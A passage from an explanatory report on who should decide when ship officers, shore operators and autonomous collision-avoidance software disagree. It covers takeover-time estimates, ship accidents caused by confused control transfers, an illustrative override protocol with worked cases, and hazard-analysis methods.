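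Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations or confidence ratings across their much larger set of experiments, so the benefit may depend on the kind of explanation. More compliance also helps only when the advice is usually good, because an explanation that made people follow every recommendation would make them follow the wrong ones too.

In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) asked four experienced officers to accept or decline manoeuvres proposed by a collision-avoidance program. Each officer watched four recorded encounters, with explanations that compared the proposed manoeuvre with the original route and one alternative. For example, an explanation could show that the proposed turn would pass further from another ship than slowing down would.

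The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four rejections came in one encounter with several ships, where the officers wanted to talk to the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that broke a collision rule. The program could not use the radio, which partly explains the disagreement. The study had no deliberately wrong proposals and did not test what would have happened after a rejection, so it cannot show whether the officers were right.

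The officers found the explanations useful, especially with several ships, but said they also added to the workload. The method is limited as a way to settle disagreements because it shows an officer only the objective on which the program's choice most improves on the alternative, and leaves out those on which the alternative is better. The explanation also uses the same data as the proposal, so if the program has missed a boat, the explanation will be wrong too, and will sound just as confident.

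Other maritime studies have mostly measured opinion and understanding. Madsen and colleagues showed seven participants suggested routes in a simulator and asked whether they found the system trustworthy and easy to interpret (*Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships*). Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) studied what navigators thought of a system that supports collision avoidance decisions (*Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*). In a larger experiment, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret information from a system in 16 traffic situations, to test how the amount of information shown affected their awareness, workload and performance.

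This is very little evidence for deciding who should command a ship. Xiang, Blanco-Davis and colleagues reviewed 81 publications in *A systematic literature review of Human-Machine Cooperation in Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* and described research on topics such as trust and transparency as still early and exploratory. The radar studies of pilots and TCAS are much larger, but they measure whether pilots followed the advice, not who was right.

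### The measurement that would settle it

A simulator experiment could give experienced officers a known mixture of right and wrong advice. Researchers would need to count separately how much of the wrong advice and how much of the right advice the officers reject.

Even a low rate of wrongly rejecting correct recommendations can outweigh the benefit of an officer's corrections. If a program is right 99% of the time, 10,000 recommendations will include 100 wrong ones. Suppose an officer catches 80 of these and chooses correctly instead. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the officer still does more harm than good by replacing more than 80 of the 9,900 correct recommendations, or about 0.8%, with wrong actions. If wrongly following the program does ten times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, that threshold rises to 800, or about 8%.

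Simulators cannot show how often officers and machines disagree on ships in service. To measure that, officers could enter their intended action before the display shows the program's recommendation, much as the German radiologists judged each scan before seeing an alert. If officers saw the recommendation first, they might simply copy it. Entering an action first would be practical when the other ship is still many miles away, but not in an emergency.

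Researchers could feasibly collect enough disagreements to measure how often the officer is right. If that share is about 16%, measuring it to within five percentage points takes about 200 disagreements. At the rate in the first example, those would arise in about 3,400 encounters, which a hundred ships with one encounter a day would have in about five weeks. But researchers would need about 200 more disagreements for each situation that the protocol treats separately, such as fog or a fishing fleet, and these would take longer to collect.

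Researchers also have to determine who was right. If the officer and the program disagree about whether there is a boat ahead, the answer often becomes clear as the ship gets closer. Disagreements about a manoeuvre are harder to settle because the ship carries out only one of the two actions. Researchers could replay the encounter in a simulator with each action and ask experienced masters to judge the results without telling them which action was the officer's. The researchers would have to guess how the other ship would have responded, so they should run the simulation with several plausible responses.

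IMO could ask for these counts in the reports it collects while governments gain experience with the voluntary MASS Code. Shipping companies and manufacturers have little reason to publish figures that might show their officers or software were wrong.

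## Whether a human has time to take over

An override is useful only if somebody has time to notice the problem, understand it and act while a manoeuvre can still work, even if that person would make a better decision than the machine. Supporters of the master's authority think good equipment can usually provide enough time, while those who favour the machine think some emergencies will always leave too little.

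### The time available and the time needed

The time available depends on how far away the other ship is, how close it can come before a manoeuvre has to begin, and how fast the two ships are closing:

time available = (present range − range at which the manoeuvre must begin) / closing speed

Suppose a ship's autonomous navigation system detects another ship 6 nautical miles away. The two are closing at 30 knots, as they would if meeting head-on at 15 knots each, and the manoeuvre must begin by the time they are 2 miles apart. They will close those 4 miles in 4/30 of an hour, so a human has 8 minutes to take over. If the system detects the other ship only at 3 miles, the human has 2 minutes, and if it does so only at 1.5 miles, it is already too late.

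The 2-mile limit allows for the time the ship takes to respond. At 30 knots the ships would cover 2 miles in four minutes, and a 300-metre ship may need about three minutes to turn 90 degrees.

When detection is late, increasing detection range helps more than slowing down. Each extra mile of range adds two minutes at this closing speed. If the ship had already slowed from 15 knots to 10, detection at 3 miles would leave only 24 seconds more, although a slower ship may also be able to start its manoeuvre later.

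The time needed to take over is the sum of several steps and depends on who is taking over. The figures below are illustrative, but the master's times for reaching the controls and understanding the situation add up to roughly the average in a survey of real masters.

| Step | Officer on the bridge | Master called from a cabin | Shore operator busy with another ship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing the alert | 5 seconds | 15 seconds | 20 seconds |
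| Reaching the controls | 0 | 90 | 5 |
| Understanding the situation | 30 | 85 | 90 |
| Deciding what to do | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Delay in the data link | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Starting the manoeuvre | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 1 min 10 s | 4 min | 2 min 42 s |

All three would have time to take over if the system detected the other ship at 6 miles, but only the officer on the bridge would have time if it did so at 3 miles. The MASS Code's "ample time" must at least mean that the time available is longer than the total time needed by whoever is supposed to take over.

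A company can also use the formula in reverse to work out when the alert must sound. At 30 knots the ships close half a mile every minute, so a master who needs 4 minutes must get the alert by the time the other ship is 4 miles away, and one who needs 11 minutes must get it by 7.5 miles. An alert that early is more likely to be unnecessary, because either ship may change course in the meantime.

### How long masters take to reach the bridge

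In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge. They reasoned that an ordinary ship already resembles an autonomous one to its master, because the officer of the watch runs it until something goes wrong. The master then has to take over quickly, often without knowing why the officer called.

On average, the masters said they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide, and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances. The longest times they gave were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 minutes for a routine call.

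Experience made no difference to the times the masters gave. Stress made little difference either. They recalled taking 3.1 minutes in their most stressful call and 3.2 in their most recent emergency. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that masters hurry to the bridge in any case and judge the urgency once they arrive. Fatigue or a cabin far from the bridge might account for some of the slowest answers, but the published results do not break the times down by either factor.

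The masters estimated that they had 10.3 minutes to resolve the most recent emergency and 8.1 to resolve the most stressful one. Even in the most stressful case, they had about five minutes to spare on average, but that average may include calls that came too late. Collision avoidance was the most common kind of stressful call, although masters must have handled many such situations before. Wróbel and colleagues take this as a sign that officers may be calling too late.

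Nine of the 47 masters gave five minutes as their time in an emergency, and eight of those nine had last served on container ships, which are fast. At 18 knots, a ship covers 1.5 miles in five minutes. If two ships approach head-on, each at that speed, the distance between them shrinks by 3 miles in that time.

The times are recollections, and nobody checked them against a ship's records. The respondents were volunteers, and only 37 of them answered every question. The paper is inconsistent about whether the times include the walk to the bridge. Respondents had to give the time they needed to reach it, but according to its discussion section, their answers don't account for the walk. If masters left out the walk, the true times are longer.

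The survey's most worrying result for autonomous ships is that only 18 of 37 masters thought the bridge's alarms and messages had been effective in the most stressful calls. Eleven called them ineffective, while 27 said the officer had handed over effectively. A master who arrived on an empty bridge would have only the alarms and displays to rely on.

Øie, Norstein and colleagues (2020), in *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS*, examined such a ship for the European Maritime Safety Agency. They held a two-day workshop in which industry experts considered a passenger ship, a coastal cargo ship and an ocean-going cargo ship, each with a bridge that would sometimes be empty and no control from shore. The experts identified ways in which every step of a takeover could fail:

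- The system gives no alert, or gives it too late, because its designers set the limits wrongly.
- The person on duty does not hear the portable alarm, has left it behind, or has let its battery run out.
- That person is somewhere slow to leave, such as inside a tank, while the only colleague is asleep or ill.
- The person hears the alarm but stays away because the machine has always coped before.
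- On the bridge, the displays are too hard to understand quickly, or the person is out of practice at steering.

These are expert judgements, so they do not show how often each failure would occur. Several of the failures would prevent a takeover no matter how much time the formula allowed. Among other measures, Øie and colleagues recommend a portable device that shows key information about the alarm, and a way to hear radio conversations with other ships while away from the bridge. The master could then begin to understand the situation on the way to the bridge, so two of the steps in the table would overlap.

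### Operators who take over from shore

People in a remote operations centre are already near their controls. Wróbel and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that an operator there needs about 20 seconds or more to take over safely, much less than a master coming from a cabin.

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested what makes taking over harder. In a simulator at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), 32 people, some of them professional navigators and others video game players, supervised autonomous ferries from shore. Each person first dealt with a critical event that the automation had detected and passed to them, then with one they had to detect themselves.

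The experiment varied five factors: the participant's background (navigator or gamer), the time spent watching beforehand (5 or 30 minutes), the number of vessels (one or three), the time available to act (20 or 60 seconds), and whether the participant had a decision-support system. Participants performed worse when they supervised three vessels, had less time to act, or had no decision support. Watching for longer affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall.

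The result for three vessels supports the concern that a shore operator with several ships will be slower to understand any one of them. The result for watching time offers limited reassurance, because the longer session lasted 30 minutes and a watch at sea commonly lasts four hours. The five factors had two settings each, which makes 32 combinations, and there were 32 participants. If the researchers used every combination once, only four people faced the hardest case of three vessels, 20 seconds and no decision support. Everybody also did the two tasks in the same order, so practice could have affected the second.

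The data link can delay a remote operator by much more than a second or two. The Dutch research institute MARIN studied remote navigation on inland waterways and considers a total loss of connection a critical concern. It concludes that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse to regain control in time, unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track. On a river the nearest bank or barge may be less than a minute away, so someone coming from elsewhere on board may be too late.

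### Displays that show the machine's reasoning

A better display could shorten the time a person needs to understand the situation. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested this in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* with 34 navigators, who saw both simple and complex traffic. The four versions of the collision-avoidance system's display differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

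Navigators who saw more of this information understood the situation better and did not report a heavier mental workload. The extra information helped them understand the situation about as well in complex traffic as in simple traffic. But when the display also showed the system's reasoning, they took longer to grasp what the system had decided and planned. The researchers therefore advise care in using such displays when time is critical.

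A display that explains more gives the officer a better understanding but takes slightly longer to read. The extra time is probably worthwhile when the officer has eight minutes to take over, but with only two, the display could use up the time it was supposed to save. A designer could show the planned manoeuvre and the most dangerous ship first, and the reasoning only if the officer asked for it. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar display that estimates the operator's workload and adjusts how much it explains.

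Extra information doesn't always help, even when there is time to read it. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) reports simulator experiments in which nautical students and licensed navigators saw the system's reasoning as labels, diagrams and simulations. Participants preferred the displays that helped them foresee what would happen next. However, the displays did not improve every aspect of their awareness, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. A person who watches a clear simulation of the machine's plan may let it happen, and would then be slow to take over if the plan was wrong.

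Explaining the system before the voyage takes no time during an emergency. In the experiment by Pharmer and colleagues in which advance instructions helped, 72 students had only eight seconds to choose a turn after the aid made its recommendation, but they already knew which factors it considered. The task was much simpler than a real encounter, because each student controlled one ship, avoided one other and could not change speed. Still, a company could use the same approach by teaching officers what its software can and cannot detect.

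### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

A crew can also lose time because they don't know who is steering their ship. This happened before dawn on 21 August 2017, when the American destroyer *John S. McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait. The sea was calm and visibility was good. The destroyer turned across the tanker's bow, and the collision killed 10 sailors and injured 48.

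The crew of the USS John S McCain had to manage a takeover of steering from one person to another, although no autonomous system was involved. *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, explains that the crew could steer the destroyer from five stations. At 04:36 the captain ordered the steering into backup manual mode, in which any station could take control without permission or acknowledgement from the station that had it.

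Shortly before 05:20 the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time. He ordered a second sailor to take over the propellers from a neighbouring console, the lee helm. During the transfer somebody also moved the steering there. The helmsman found that the wheel no longer worked and reported a loss of steering at about 05:21. The tanker was then less than 0.3 miles away on the port side.

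The steering worked throughout, according to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019). The helmsman had been holding a little right rudder against the current. Once the lee helm had control, nobody ordered right rudder, so the ship began to turn left towards the tanker.

The captain then ordered the ship to slow down. During the transfer, the crew had also accidentally unlinked the two throttles, so the lee helmsman slowed only the port propeller. The faster starboard propeller made the ship turn left more sharply. Sailors at the aft steering station took control, and the rudder swung 33 degrees to the left. The Singaporean report describes this as a steering test, while the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* explains that the aft station was already set to that angle when it took over. Control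 changed hands several more times. By the time the crew had applied right rudder and almost stopped the turn, it was just before 05:24 and the tanker was about to hit them.

The crew had nearly three minutes to use a quick remedy. The NTSB concluded that pressing an emergency override button at the ship control console would have restored steering control and probably avoided the collision, according to findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. Nobody pressed the button, and Professional Mariner reports that the crew did not fully understand it and believed it sent control to an aft station.

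Fourteen people were already on the bridge, so more would not necessarily have helped. The written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations, and the touch-screen design made errors more likely. The lee helmsman was on temporary assignment from a cruiser with a very different console, and was acutely tired. The NTSB mainly criticized the Navy's oversight, which had allowed poor training and inadequate procedures.

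In this accident, only one station was steering the destroyer at any moment, but the crew did not know which. The MASS Code's provision that only one place should have control at a time would therefore not by itself have prevented the accident. The Code also provides that each place should show which place has control, and this addresses the failure if people can read the indication at a glance.

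The tanker's crew had even less time. Their radar could warn them of a ship due to pass within 3 miles in the next 12 minutes, but only if they had selected it for tracking. The destroyer was not transmitting on AIS, and the tanker's electronic chart first showed it as a tracked ship just over a minute before the collision. The tanker's master at first thought the destroyer would pass ahead. The NTSB concluded that he could not reasonably have recognised the danger before it was too late to manoeuvre.

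People can also be too slow when a real fault occurs in front of them. On 25 August 2023 the cargo ship *BBC Africa* was leaving the Houston Ship Channel when its crew transferred the steering from one side of the bridge to the centre. A component failed and the rudder swung hard to port. According to MarineLink, the chief officer pressed the same control button several times, but it didn't work. After about a minute the master regained control of the rudder with an emergency override, too late to avoid a moored ship. Both officers were beside the controls, so they spent most of that minute finding the action that would work.

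The two accidents suggest that a takeover time should include the time needed to find out who has control and regain it. Practice could reduce this to a few seconds, since the button on the destroyer and the override on the *BBC Africa* were both within reach. The NTSB recommended that crews of destroyers with this system steer in its computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, because backup manual mode removes a safeguard against accidental transfers. Backup manual mode does let one station take over at once when another fails. A ship needs that ability, but the crew should have to take a deliberate and obvious action to use it.

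### Better displays or a machine that acts

Supporters of the master's authority can cite much of this evidence. The surveyed masters usually had more time than they needed, and decision support improved the performance of the shore operators. The *McCain*'s crew could probably have saved the ship by pressing one button. On this reading, companies should improve alarms, displays and training before they consider giving the machine the final decision.

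Those who would let the machine act can reply that improvements cannot remove the slowest steps or make other ships predictable. A master still has to wake up and walk to the bridge, and another ship may turn when it is already close. An example with invented figures shows how both sides can be partly right. Suppose that masters need 3 minutes in 80% of calls and 5 minutes in the rest, and that the time available varies like this:

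| Time available | Share of encounters | Master needs 3 minutes | Master needs 5 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 minutes | 90% | In time | In time |
| 4 minutes | 8% | In time | Too late |
| 1 minute | 2% | Too late | Too late |

On average, the master has about 7.5 minutes to take over and needs 3.4. If the two times are independent, the master is too late in 36 of every 1,000 encounters. Better alarms and displays that saved 90 seconds would reduce this to 20, because even the slower responses would then take less than 4 minutes. In practice, the master could be too late more often, because fog both shortens the detection range and makes the traffic harder to understand.

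In those 20 encounters, a decision that had to come from the master would come too late. An officer already on the bridge would decide sooner than a master in a cabin but, according to the earlier table, would still be ten seconds late. There is therefore a good case for letting the machine act in these encounters, provided it can choose a safe manoeuvre.

That condition may be hard to meet. There may be only a minute to act because the sensors detected the other vessel late. The software then has only a short track from which to estimate the other vessel's course and speed, so its recommendation is least reliable when nobody has time to check it. The data are much better if time is short because a ship that the software has followed for half an hour suddenly turns. A company could reasonably let the machine act alone after a sudden turn but, after a late detection, restrict it to a manoeuvre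 that would be safe for a wide range of possible courses, if one exists.

### What researchers should measure

To determine how much authority the machine needs, researchers should compare the full range of times available with the full range of times needed. They could estimate the times available from ships' existing radar and AIS recordings. For each encounter, they would measure the time from when the system first had enough data to raise an alert to the latest moment an effective manoeuvre could have begun. They would include encounters in which the ship manoeuvred in good time, because these also show how long the crew could have waited.

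The time a person needs to take over is hard to measure because people respond differently when they expect a test. A company could call masters to the bridge without warning, at various hours and in safe waters, and record how long they took to arrive and how long it was before they could correctly describe the traffic and say who had control. In a simulator, researchers could also measure the time to the first helm order and check whether the order was right.

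The slowest responses matter most, and a few drills could easily miss them. A company would need about 60 surprise calls to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one response from the slowest 5%. A single ship could hardly disturb its master so often, but a fleet of 30 could make 60 calls with two per ship.

Trials on real vessels would show whether simulator times are realistic. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes one in which five participants, playing a captain responsible for ten ferries, took control of a small uncrewed vessel from a shore centre. It took place in a sheltered harbour basin, and the researchers used it mainly to explore awareness, workload and trust. In a larger trial, researchers could time each step and cut the data link without warning. Veitch (2023) has published the raw data from the NTNU experiment, so other researchers can already examine the reaction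 times behind the averages.

Displays also need testing under time limits. Researchers could give officers one, two or four minutes with a fuller display and with a simpler one, and count how many chose a safe action. If more officers did so with the fuller display at four minutes but fewer at one, the ship could switch to the simpler display when time was short.

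## Designing a protocol for a ship: trade-offs and a worked example

A company that writes a protocol has to make six choices, and every option has a cost.

| Choice | Option | What it gains | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much to settle in advance | Fixed rule | Everyone knows at once who decides, and crews can practise | It will be wrong in some situation nobody foresaw |
| | Discretion | The people on the spot can fit the decision to the facts | They may argue or hesitate when time is short |
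| How to override | One action | Control passes immediately | Somebody may do it by accident |
| | Action and confirmation | Fewer accidental overrides | Seconds, and a step that people may forget under stress |
| Default action | The machine's | The ship acts even if everyone is busy | An error that nobody has noticed goes ahead |
| | The human's | It fits the master's legal responsibility | It is no help if the human has not chosen anything |
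| | The more cautious | It limits the harm when one side has missed a danger | It needs a definition of caution that works in traffic |
| Advice from the machine | Officers must answer | The company learns when they disagree | Extra work, and a habit of pressing the button unread |
| | Officers may ignore it | They can keep watching the traffic | Silence may mean rejection or inattention |
| Whom to involve | A third party | A second opinion, perhaps with new information | Time, and each may leave the decision to the other |
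| | Nobody | Speed and clear responsibility | Nobody catches a mistake |
| Number of rules | One for all dangers | It is easy to remember | It fits some dangers badly |
| | One for each danger | Each rule fits its danger | The crew must first agree which danger they face |

A protocol that combines fixed rules with discretion usually works better than one that relies on either alone. A fixed rule suits the last minute or two before a possible collision, as it does for pilots who receive a TCAS instruction, while a master with hours to plan a route has time to use discretion.

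IMO asks for an override control that is simple and takes effect immediately, which favours a single action. But Øie and colleagues warn that operators who distrust the system, or are confused about its mode, may override it when it is working properly. Requiring two presses of the same button is poor protection, because somebody on a drillship once pressed such a button twice by accident. A switch under a hinged cover needs a deliberate movement, and the display can prompt the operator for a reason once the danger is over.

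The builder can also wire the order of priority into the ship. Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues (2024), in *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description*, give an example in which a remote operator's joystick works through a separate controller on board. The thrusters respond first to levers for the individual thrusters, then to this controller, and last to the autonomous navigation system. An operator could therefore take control even if the navigation software had frozen.

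Requiring an officer to answer every recommendation would take up a lot of their attention. If the software made ten recommendations an hour and each took 15 seconds to answer, the officer would spend ten minutes of a four-hour watch answering them. A company could instead require an answer only when the officer's action differs from the recommendation and the predicted passing distance is below the company's minimum.

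A third party is most useful if they have a different source of information. Under the RBAT method, the same person can make the decision in several safeguards, but analysts may not count more safeguards than there are independent ways of detecting the danger. A shore operator who looks at the ship's radar picture may interpret it better than the officer, but will not see a boat the radar has missed.

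Separate rules for collisions, groundings and storms would fit each danger better, but one emergency can involve all three. Sorting conflicts by the time left to act avoids an argument about which rule applies.

### When the more cautious action stands

A company can adopt the rule that the more cautious action stands without knowing how often its officers or its software are right. The rule works well when the more cautious action delays the ship by only a few minutes, as in the earlier example of the possible unlit boat.

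Caution is difficult to measure. Judging it by predicted passing distance, the obvious measure, can lead two ships to cancel out each other's manoeuvres. Suppose two ships are 4 nautical miles apart and meeting almost head-on, each at 15 knots. If neither turns, they will pass starboard side to starboard side at 0.2 miles, or about 370 metres. The table shows how 30-degree turns would change that distance, ignoring the time the ships need to turn.

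| Own ship | Other ship holds its course | Other ship turns to starboard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holds its course | 0.2 miles | 0.8 miles |
| Turns to port | 1.2 miles | 0.2 miles |
| Turns to starboard | 0.8 miles | 1.8 miles |

Suppose the officer wants to turn to port, away from the other ship, and the software recommends starboard. If both calculations assume that the other ship will hold its course, port looks more cautious, because the ships would pass 1.2 miles apart instead of 0.8. But under the COLREGs head-on rule, both ships should turn to starboard. If the other ship does so while the officer turns to port, the two turns cancel out and the ships pass 0.2 miles apart, as if neither had turned.

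It is safer to compare the worst result of each action. A turn to port could leave only 0.2 miles between the ships, while a turn to starboard leaves at least 0.8, so starboard is the more cautious choice. Software can repeat this calculation for several movements of the other ship, but someone has to decide which movements are plausible.

Stopping in a traffic lane can cause a collision, even though it may seem the most cautious action. Suppose another ship is following a mile astern at the same 15 knots. If the ship in front dropped to 3 knots at once, the ship behind would have five minutes to avoid it, perhaps by turning towards a third ship. A very slow ship also steers poorly and drifts with the current. Kvinnesland and colleagues want analysts to list the parts of a voyage in which each safeguard is unsuitable. A company could do this for stopping by allowing it in open water but not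 in a lane with another ship close behind.

People may also disagree about which action is cautious because they are thinking of different dangers. For example, turning away from a ferry may take the ship towards a shoal. And if the higher estimate of risk always prevails, software that produces many false alarms could slow the ship all day.

A company can avoid some of these problems by combining the dangers that the officer and the system have each detected, instead of choosing between the actions they propose. If either one reports a boat, the boat counts as real until somebody has checked, and the system looks for a manoeuvre that avoids everything on the combined list. This doesn't help when the officer and the system agree on the facts but disagree about what to do, so the protocol still needs a default action.

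### An illustrative protocol

The protocol below is an illustration for a cargo ship with a crew, an autonomous navigation system that normally steers, and a remote operations centre. The master is on board, as the MASS Code requires when a ship has a crew. No company or flag state has tested the protocol, and a real one would need limits based on measurements from the ship itself.

The time left is the time until the last moment at which a manoeuvre could still work.

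| Time left | Who decides | Duty to consult | Default action | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 60 minutes | The master, who needs a safety reason to refuse the more cautious route | The master hears the centre and the officer of the watch | At the last point where both routes are open, the ship takes the one further from the danger | Both proposals, the age of each forecast, and the master's reason |
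| 15 to 60 minutes | The master if on the bridge, otherwise the officer of the watch | The officer calls the master if the disagreement continues | The ship keeps its course and speed, and the system calls the master when 15 minutes remain | The recommendation, the officer's choice, and the time of any call |
| 2 to 15 minutes | The master if on the bridge, otherwise the officer of the watch | None; the centre may give information but not orders | The decision passes to the system when 2 minutes remain | Every danger reported and every change of control |
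| Less than 2 minutes | The system, for dangers it has detected, unless the bridge overrides it | None | The system carries out the manoeuvre whose worst likely result is least bad | An automatic log, and the officer's account after the watch |

Six rules apply whatever the time left:

1. A conflict begins when somebody rejects or cancels the system's action, or when the centre objects to the ship's plan.
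2. Any danger that a person or the system reports counts as real until somebody has checked it by another means.
3. If only a person on the bridge has detected a danger, the bridge decides how to avoid it, however little time is left.
4. One covered switch gives the bridge immediate control of the rudder and engine.
5. The centre may steer only after the bridge has handed over control. If the link fails, control returns to the bridge and the centre's unfinished orders lapse.
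6. The master approves the limits and any alternative routes before sailing, and may make the limits stricter during the voyage.

The limits are based on the earlier estimates of how long people need to take over. An officer on the bridge needs about 70 seconds, so a two-minute limit leaves a margin. A slow master may need 11 minutes, so calling with 15 minutes left leaves four to spare.

In the last two minutes, the system may act first, but the bridge can still override it. This override should keep the protocol consistent with the master's overriding authority under the ISM Code.

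### Case 1: unlit fishing boats to starboard

In the earlier crossing example, the other ship is 7.8 miles away, and the system recommends a 30-degree turn to starboard that would give a passing distance of 2.2 miles. It is dusk, and the master, who is on the bridge, sees unlit fishing boats to starboard that do not appear on the display.

If the ship must begin its manoeuvre by the time the other ship is 2 miles away, about 18 minutes are left, and the master decides. The master marks the boats on the display, and the system searches for a manoeuvre that avoids them too. Slowing to 8 knots would also give a passing distance of 2.2 miles, if the ship could slow down at once, and would not take the ship towards the boats. The system's recommendation may well match the master's judgement once the system has the missing information.

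The case is much harder with 90 seconds left. The system has already begun the turn, and the master may cancel it because only the master has seen the boats. But cancelling the turn does not avoid the other ship, so the master must choose another manoeuvre within seconds. A large ship may have none that avoids both dangers. If the boats are only shadows on the water, the override could cause a collision that the turn would have prevented.

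The marks also have to expire. Otherwise a nervous officer could fill the display with marks for boats that have since moved away, and leave the system without any permitted route.

### Case 2: the shore orders a detour round a storm

A ship is making 15 knots towards a storm two days ahead. The centre has a newer forecast and orders a 150-mile detour that would add 10 hours, but the master refuses.

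The centre cannot load the new route on its own, because IMO expects the master to approve any change to the voyage plan before the navigation system uses it. This protects the master from a bad order, but the ship continues towards the storm while the master and the centre argue. The protocol therefore needs a deadline. Before sailing, the master approves both the direct route and a detour, and identifies the last point at which the ship can still take either. If the master has not decided by then, the ship takes the detour.

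A refusal is a decision, though, so the default does not apply and the master's reason matters. If the detour would expose the ship to heavy side-on seas that could shift its cargo, the refusal stands, and SOLAS protects it. If the master only wants to arrive on time, the ship takes the detour. If the centre wanted to send the ship through the storm and the master preferred to go round, the master would need no reason.

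A determined master can always give a safety reason, and the captain of *El Faro* seems to have believed that his route was safe. The protocol might still have helped him, because he would have had to record the age of his forecast and might have noticed that it was six hours behind.

The ship's own systems can also provide evidence. Under paragraph 19.2.4 of the MASS Code, IMO expects a ship's stability control system to be able to suggest remedies if the approved voyage plan may take the ship beyond its stability limits. The system should also measure the ship's motions and suggest changes of speed and course to suit the waves. The master and the centre could then discuss these measurements and suggestions as well as their forecasts.

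### Case 3: the link drops during a disagreement

The officer of the watch has handed the steering to the centre while dealing with an alarm. The centre begins a turn to port. The officer objects, and the link fails before the centre replies.

Without a rule for this, the ship might keep turning with nobody in control. The centre could believe the officer had accepted the turn, while the officer believed the centre had cancelled it. An old order might also reach the rudder minutes later, when the link returned.

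Under the protocol, control returns to the bridge and the centre's order lapses. The autonomous navigation system steers until the officer is ready, and continues the turn only if it would do so without the centre's order. When the link returns, the centre has to ask for control again. Otherwise, control could switch between the ship and the centre every time a weak signal dropped or returned.

Under paragraph 17.2.7, IMO also expects the ship and the centre to rank their data in advance, so that the most important data get through when the link weakens. The company should rank orders, objections and replies above video, because a short text objection could get through on a link too weak for video.

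The link may also have failed because somebody attacked the centre. In that case the ship should not accept the operator's word that all is well. Under paragraph 12.4.3, it should resume communication only after somebody has checked that the centre is secure.

### Hazard analysis with STPA and RBAT

The MASS Code calls for a risk assessment, and a footnote lists System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and RBAT among the methods.

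STPA, which the engineer Nancy Leveson introduced, suits conflicts between officers and programs because it can reveal accidents in which nothing has broken. An officer and a program can each work as intended and still jointly cause a collision. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back, look for unsafe control actions, and work out how each could happen and lead to a loss. The method has four types of unsafe control action, shown here for the override switch.

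| Type of unsafe action | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Somebody fails to act | The officer sees the boats but lets the system turn towards them |
| The action itself creates a hazard | The officer cancels a turn that was avoiding a ship nobody on the bridge had noticed |
| The timing or order is wrong | The officer cancels the turn before choosing another manoeuvre |
| The action ends too soon or lasts too long | The officer returns control to the system while the boats are still ahead |

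An officer might cancel a necessary turn because the display showed the turn but not the ship it was avoiding. The company could then change the display to highlight that ship as soon as anyone lifts the cover of the switch. The illustrative protocol also has a gap, because it lets the officer cancel a manoeuvre but doesn't offer a replacement. The system could keep its next-best manoeuvre on the display for the officer to accept with one press.

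*STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship* (2025), a Korean study of ships with partly degraded systems, identified 31 unsafe control actions and 92 scenarios in which they could lead to losses, which gives an idea of how much work such an analysis involves. Only 10 of the 92 scenarios concerned human interaction, compared with 21 for navigation and 20 for propulsion. These counts come from expert workshops, published studies and a draft of the MASS Code, so they do not measure how often each problem would occur. The researchers also acknowledge that STPA can miss events outside the system boundary the analysts drew.

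In the studies covered by *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025), researchers explicitly considered communication between the ship and the centre only when they used STPA.

RBAT is more useful for counting safeguards. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) hired DNV to develop it for governments that have to assess early designs. In 19 steps, analysts describe who performs each task, identify what could go wrong and judge which safeguards would prevent an accident. When they consider a second safeguard, they have to assume the first had no effect. Kvinnesland and colleagues rate a system's built-in fault detection as moderate at best. Each independent safeguard raises the rating by one level, first to medium and then to high.

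Suppose the built-in checks are rated moderate and the system has not detected the fishing boats. An officer keeping watch by eye is an independent safeguard, so the rating rises to medium. A shore operator who relies on the same radar and cameras as the system adds nothing if those sensors cannot detect the boats. If the officer leaves the bridge and waits for alarms, the rating falls back to moderate, because the system will not raise an alarm about boats it has missed.

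EMSA considers it a strength that RBAT does not need probability estimates. This helps with new kinds of ship that have no accident history, but it makes the ratings depend on the analysts' judgement of whether a safeguard would work. RBAT is also designed to find failures and exceeded limits, so it might not reveal a dispute over whether to pass at 1.4 or 2 miles. A company should therefore use STPA to find the conflicts and RBAT to check the safeguards. *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)*, a position paper from IACS, the association of classification societies, announces a forthcoming recommendation on risk assessment techniques.

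### Drills with wrong advice

Drills can show whether people can follow the protocol under pressure. IMO expects crews and remote operators to train together for emergencies and system failures, and wants test plans to consider incorrect and unexpected inputs. It does not specifically mention drills in which a working system gives bad advice.

A company could give each officer 20 simulated encounters, make the system's advice wrong in four, and count rejections of good and bad advice separately. In some encounters, instructors could also cut the link or delay the master. They should check whether the officer called the master in time and whether everyone could say who had control.

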